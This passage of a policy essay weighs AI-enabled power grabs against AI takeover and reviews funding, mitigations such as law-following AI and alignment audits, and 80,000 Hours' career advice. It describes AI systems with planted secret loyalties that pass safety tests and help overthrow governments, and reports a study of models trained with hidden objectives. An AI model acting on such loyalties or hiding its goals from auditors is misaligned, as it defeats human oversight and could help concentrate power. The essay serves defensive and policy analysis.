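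This seems the better way to frame the choice. Keeping dangerous technology out of most people's hands requires some central authority, but that authority can still be subject to oversight. However, whoever enforces the restrictions would be well placed to remove that oversight.

### Two similar threats

AI takeover and an AI-enabled power grab could look much the same until near the end. In both, AI systems pass their safety tests, spread through government and the armed forces, and then help overthrow the people in charge. The main differences that Davidson describes in AXRP are these:

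| | AI takeover | AI-enabled power grab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the harmful goal | An accident of training | A person who instils a secret loyalty or openly demands obedience |
| Who works out how to pass the tests | The AI system, without practice | The plotters, who can use many AI systems and train the model on the tests |
| Effect of solving alignment | Removes the main cause | Leaves the danger in place, and may embolden plotters |
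| Who ends up in control | AI systems | People, if their AI systems stay loyal |

Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can deceive their developers unaided, because plotters can practise. One threat can also lead to the other. For example, a president who wrongly believed a robot army was loyal might use it in a coup, which could make an AI takeover easier.

Filan suggested that this danger would deter company leaders, since even a one-in-twenty chance of causing an AI takeover would be a bad bet for people who already live well. Davidson agreed that the fear would help, but he expected companies to deploy their systems widely despite some risk of misalignment. He did not think that adding a secret loyalty would necessarily worry them much more.

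### Which would be worse

Davidson compares the two kinds of takeover in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He judges the AI systems of the time to be nicer and more honest than people, since developers had rewarded them for good behaviour, whereas evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness. But most people and most AI systems would not try to seize power, so he looks at those that would.

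This at first makes AI look worse, because nobody knows how strange its values might be. Suppose, using invented scores, that human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI values follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and any human or AI system that scores below −1 seizes power. The humans who seize power then average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8, even though AI systems have better values on average.

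Davidson thinks this picture is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their willingness to break rules than on how good their long-term goals are. If AI systems took over, developers would have failed to make them obedient, but might still have taught them to care about some good things. But the humans most likely to seize power tend to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some might act out of sadism or revenge. Unless they followed AI advice, they might also make disastrous mistakes that a superintelligent AI would avoid. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

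Several readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the discussion site LessWrong think AI takeover would be worse. One argues that an AI system with unintended goals is much more likely than a person to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants that. Another replies that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that without that need, Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first reader answers that survivors could still hope for something better. That answer is less convincing if the regime is permanent, though even then the survivors' lives might be worth living.

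Other commenters doubt that future AI systems will be as nice as current ones. They expect more training in which automated tests reward a system for completing tasks, and think this will produce goals nobody intended. Davidson partly agrees, expecting such systems to waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value. The possible change in training is a serious weakness in his case, because his evidence about the character of AI comes mostly from chatbots trained differently.

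80,000 Hours says it is not obvious that either extreme power concentration or AI takeover would be much worse than the other. According to Hadshar, some people think the difference hardly matters, because most of the value of the future would be lost in both cases. These arguments do not show which outcome is worse, but they undermine any assumption that human rule must be much better simply because the rulers are human.

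### Which should come first

80,000 Hours still ranks AI takeover first. But when it raised power grabs in its ranking in June 2025, it said that, despite its doubts about how likely or severe they were, working to prevent them "might be even more important" than working on AI takeover, especially because so few people were doing it.

A Coefficient Giving employee commenting on *New 80k problem profile* goes further, rating the risk from power concentration "equal or greater". They note that effective altruists and AI safety researchers have historically focused more on misalignment, and are not sure that this choice has held up. They give no argument for the rating, so the comment is mainly evidence that people close to 80,000 Hours disagree.

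Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance, according to AXRP. He also thinks human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, which is consistent with this ranking if he thinks AI takeover is sufficiently more likely. He ranks coups above terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons because far more people want power than want to kill everyone, though he says he has not studied that comparison in depth.

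However, Davidson considers coups more important than AI takeover for the next person deciding what to work on, once he accounts for how few people work on each problem. 80,000 Hours uses the same standard to define a pressing problem. If he is right, power concentration should rank above AI takeover even if AI takeover is the bigger danger.

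## How neglected and solvable the problem is, and what readers are told to do

Davidson's case for prioritising coups over AI takeover depends on how few people work on coups. 80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who are trying to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration, and fewer still who do it full time. In 2026, someone in the field estimated that perhaps a dozen people work on it full time. Both figures are impressions, not survey results.

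### Who pays for the work

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme, though it said more money was available privately. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ran the programme and planned to give between $1 million and $4 million in total, according to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute reviewed applications in two rounds, starting in July and October 2024, and chose 13 projects. It does not state how much any of them received.

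Some of those projects deal more with ordinary corporate power than with extreme power concentration. One tracks AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and another is building a system that would pay publishers when AI companies use their data. A project that forecasts how power structures might become permanent is closer to Hadshar's subject. So the funding for work on extreme power concentration was probably less than the headline figure.

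More money became available in 2026, when Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications until 2 July. Longview expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. A grant at the top of both ranges would total $3 million, three-quarters of the maximum the Future of Life Institute offered for its whole programme. A second track pays individuals, usually for about three months, to move into the field.

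Longview's twelve priority areas are foundational research, monitoring of events, AI integrity and secret loyalties, company policies, law-following AI, oversight of government AI, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, political economy, AI tools for citizens, computing power in democracies, and field-building. It asks applicants to concentrate on extreme power concentration instead of existing inequality or AI safety in general. The call shows that Longview is willing to fund this work, but Longview has not listed any awards, so it is not yet clear how many people the call has added to the field.

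In a related call with a broader purpose, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI development safe. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and Astralis expected to decide within eight weeks.

### What a small field is worth

By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. The table shows how much this difference could matter if 40 people work on power concentration and both problems are equally large. Its solvability figures are invented.

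| | Power concentration | AI alignment and control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People already working on it | 40 | 1,000 |
| Increase from one more person | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve | 0.4% | 10% |
| Share that one more person would solve | 0.01% | 0.01% |

One more person adds 25 times as much to the smaller field, relative to its size. If the two problems were equally solvable, that person would do 25 times as much good by joining the smaller field, but this advantage disappears if the smaller field's problem is 25 times harder to solve.

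The advantage also depends on who is counted. It would be about 83-fold if the smaller field had only a dozen people, and 2.5-fold if it had 400. A Coefficient Giving employee commenting on *New 80k problem profile* hopes for growth on roughly that scale, with ten times as many people usefully working on the risk by 2027. Some of the 1,000 alignment researchers develop audits that would also expose a secret loyalty, so counting only specialists in power concentration understates the help the problem already gets.

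### Whether anyone could prevent it

Solvability therefore matters a great deal, and it is the factor 80,000 Hours knows least about. Its main reasons for optimism are that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme power concentration, and that researchers have only just started looking for measures but have already found some that look achievable.

One objection is that people may be unable to stop the forces that would concentrate power, such as AI replacing workers or one developer pulling far ahead. 80,000 Hours accepts that if an intelligence explosion gave one developer exclusive access to "godlike" AI, what happened next would arguably be up to that developer. Powerful people could also remove safeguards once these became inconvenient. 80,000 Hours answers that nobody knows yet how strong these forces will be, and that people may be able to limit them.

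That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the problem is as solvable as better-understood ones. 80,000 Hours does not claim that it is, and says it is unclear how much of the problem would remain if governments and companies adopted every measure on its list.

### How the main measures would work

**Law-following AI.** Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and developers could train the AI systems that replace them to do the same.

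The hard part is deciding what the law requires. Longview Philanthropy gives the example of an order that looks valid but that an AI system expects a court to strike down. If the system refuses, it puts its own legal forecast above an official's authority. If it obeys until a court rules, a coup could be over by then. Some lawful orders would also concentrate power, and rulers who controlled the legislature could change the law.

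AI companies have adopted narrower rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The constitution prohibits those models from ever helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company itself to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power.

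A model may not follow a written rule, so 80,000 Hours wants people to test such rules by looking for ways around them. Rules for general-access models also don't cover some of the systems that would matter most in a coup. Longview wants companies to publish the rules for models they build for governments, armies and internal use.

**Alignment audits and internal security.** Auditors look for secret loyalties by testing a model's behaviour, studying its internal workings and searching its training data. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested these methods in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its internals or training data, failed.

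This is encouraging, but 80,000 Hours says the hidden goals researchers have planted so far are very basic and easy to detect. Someone plotting inside a company would try harder to hide a goal, and could refuse auditors the access that the three successful teams had.

Internal security would make it harder to plant the loyalty. Longview suggests restricting who can reach a model's training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and keeping logs that outsiders can check. A company could also compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights and file it with an independent registry. If anyone altered the model after an audit, its fingerprint would no longer match the registered one.

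A drawback of tighter security is that it slows the spread of AI capabilities to others. But 80,000 Hours expects it to reduce power concentration overall, because it also stops insiders from misusing the systems.

**Wider access and transparency.** If many organisations have comparable AI, they can check one another's power. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Building data centres in democracies outside the United States would spread the ability to run AI systems. Contracts between developers and governments could prevent either side from gaining too much influence.

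Transparency would let outsiders notice a problem in time to act. Companies would have to disclose what their AI can do, how they use it and which rules it follows. Longview proposes treating the logs of governments' AI agents as official records, with restricted access, so that legislators and courts could examine what the agents did.

Outsiders had gained some access by late 2026, as METR's study of Anthropic showed, but METR was measuring the speed of research and wasn't looking for secret loyalties.

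Whistleblower protection would make it harder to conspire, because employees could report plotters without losing their jobs. This works only while companies and governments still have employees who know what is going on. Longview therefore also wants to fund systems through which government AI could report illegal requests. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, still listed better protection for human whistleblowers among the policies he wanted the United States to adopt.

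Better AI tools for reasoning could help people notice that they were losing power and organise against it. Longview imagines giving every journalist, judge and legislative aide the equivalent of a balanced, expert research team. It doubts that the market will supply enough of these tools, because leading developers have other priorities. The Future of Life Foundation has run a fellowship to develop AI for human reasoning, but this early work does not show that such tools can protect a democracy.

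Most of these measures address deliberate power grabs or the erosion of public understanding. They would do less about economic forces, since a company could obey every law, pass every audit and still supply most of a government's revenue. Longview's call includes new systems of taxation and redistribution, which 80,000 Hours leaves out of its list. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says she wishes people understood better which route to power concentration matters most, because many measures help with only one. She suggests that disclosing who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, might help with all of them.

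### How the work could backfire

80,000 Hours worries that warning about power grabs could make them more likely. Publicity could give ambitious people ideas, provoke opposition from those who stand to gain, or start a scramble in which people try to seize power because they think others are about to. Some measures might only shift the risk from one group to another. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials.

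80,000 Hours advises people without good judgement on such matters, or anyone to give them good feedback, to work on something else. It recommends less adversarial language and considers "power grabs" more inflammatory than "power concentration". It also prefers work that plotters could not easily use, such as audits, over detailed accounts of how someone might seize power.

Yet its reading list includes Forethought's paper on coups and an essay called *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. This tension is hard to avoid, because people need to understand a threat before they can defend against it. An ambitious executive probably needs less help imagining a coup than a legislator needs preventing one, but this judgement is untested.

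Longview asks applicants to consider how others could misuse their results. It warns, for instance, that measures to protect AI systems from tampering could let the state control how companies train them. It also excludes partisan proposals and any that aim to influence elections.

### The career advice

For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind but not to work on it directly, because the field is very new and badly executed plans could backfire. But it tells people who are well placed to work on the problem that "it's pretty likely to be your best option".

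Bearing the risk in mind matters most for people who work at AI companies or in AI governance and safety. Their policies and technologies could concentrate power by accident, and they might prevent this by thinking about it in advance.

80,000 Hours does not yet feel confident about directing many people to any particular measure, and says there are few jobs working directly on the problem. It does think some people could start doing good work on four agendas:

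- law-following AI
- alignment audits and other protection against tampering
- AI tools that help people reason and coordinate
- policies that distribute power over AI, an agenda it calls less well defined than the other three

This advice seems at odds with ranking the problem second on a list of those where one more person can do the most good. The two are compatible if people differ greatly in how much they could contribute. A lawyer who could work out how an AI system should judge a doubtful order might do more good on this problem than on any other, while someone less suited might find no job or make things worse. The ranking would then describe the best opportunities for a few people.

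But the formula behind the ranking hides this variation by using a single figure for what an extra person achieves. Readers who see only the list could reasonably conclude that they should try to enter the field, but in the article 80,000 Hours tells most readers not to. It also labels the article's depth of research "exploratory" and its subject "highest priority".

In its *Expression of interest (power concentration)* form, Forethought offered funding, introductions, conversations with experts and help setting up projects to people who wanted to enter the field. It sought expertise in areas such as national security, information security and democratic backsliding, but applicants did not need a concrete idea. The form's closing date was 1 February 2026, though 80,000 Hours was still directing readers to it after July.

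The Coefficient Giving employee also invited people with plans in the area to apply to their team for money to change careers, without giving a deadline. The employee expected "rough going for the first 50 people", who would have to work out what the field should do. That supports 80,000 Hours' caution, since people who need a well-defined job would struggle there.

### A ban on superintelligence

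Michael, a reader of *New 80k problem profile*, objected that the article left out his favourite solution, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that less capable AI might already be enough to concentrate power dangerously, so governments might have to ban AGI, which might require banning AI development "pretty soon".

Her reply suggests that a ban on superintelligence alone might be too narrow. But that does not explain why the article leaves out a ban, since no measure on its list would be enough by itself either.

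80,000 Hours has since added a link to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast episode it recorded in July 2026. In it, Kokotajlo describes "Plan A", which is close to what Michael asked for. The United States and China would agree to prevent intelligence explosions and would verify each other's compliance. AI would reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and development would then pause. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040, or later if researchers had not solved alignment.

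Kokotajlo argues that Plan A would limit power concentration in two main ways. Without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead would not turn into an overwhelming advantage, so several companies in several countries could reach similar levels. Developers would also have to publish how they train their models, so the public could look for hidden loyalties to an executive or a president. If that were politically impossible, he would accept independent auditors, but he thinks companies or governments might corrupt them.

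He does not claim that this would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. In one of his group's role-playing exercises, the AI systems were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

Plan A also leaves much of the economic problem unsolved. Kokotajlo's team imagines only 8% of Americans having jobs by 2036–37, with a dividend supporting everyone else. People would be materially comfortable, but few could still go on strike.

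Kokotajlo says that shutting down AI development might be even better than Plan A for avoiding power concentration, but he prefers Plan A because he expects a shutdown to be less stable. A new president might abandon it, or a secret project might eventually build something dangerous while everyone else had stopped. He and his coauthors still put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A, or something like it, at only about 5–20%.

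Readers who follow the link will find a detailed comparison of a slowdown and a shutdown. But the article's list of measures and its four agendas still include neither, so 80,000 Hours has only partly answered Michael's objection.
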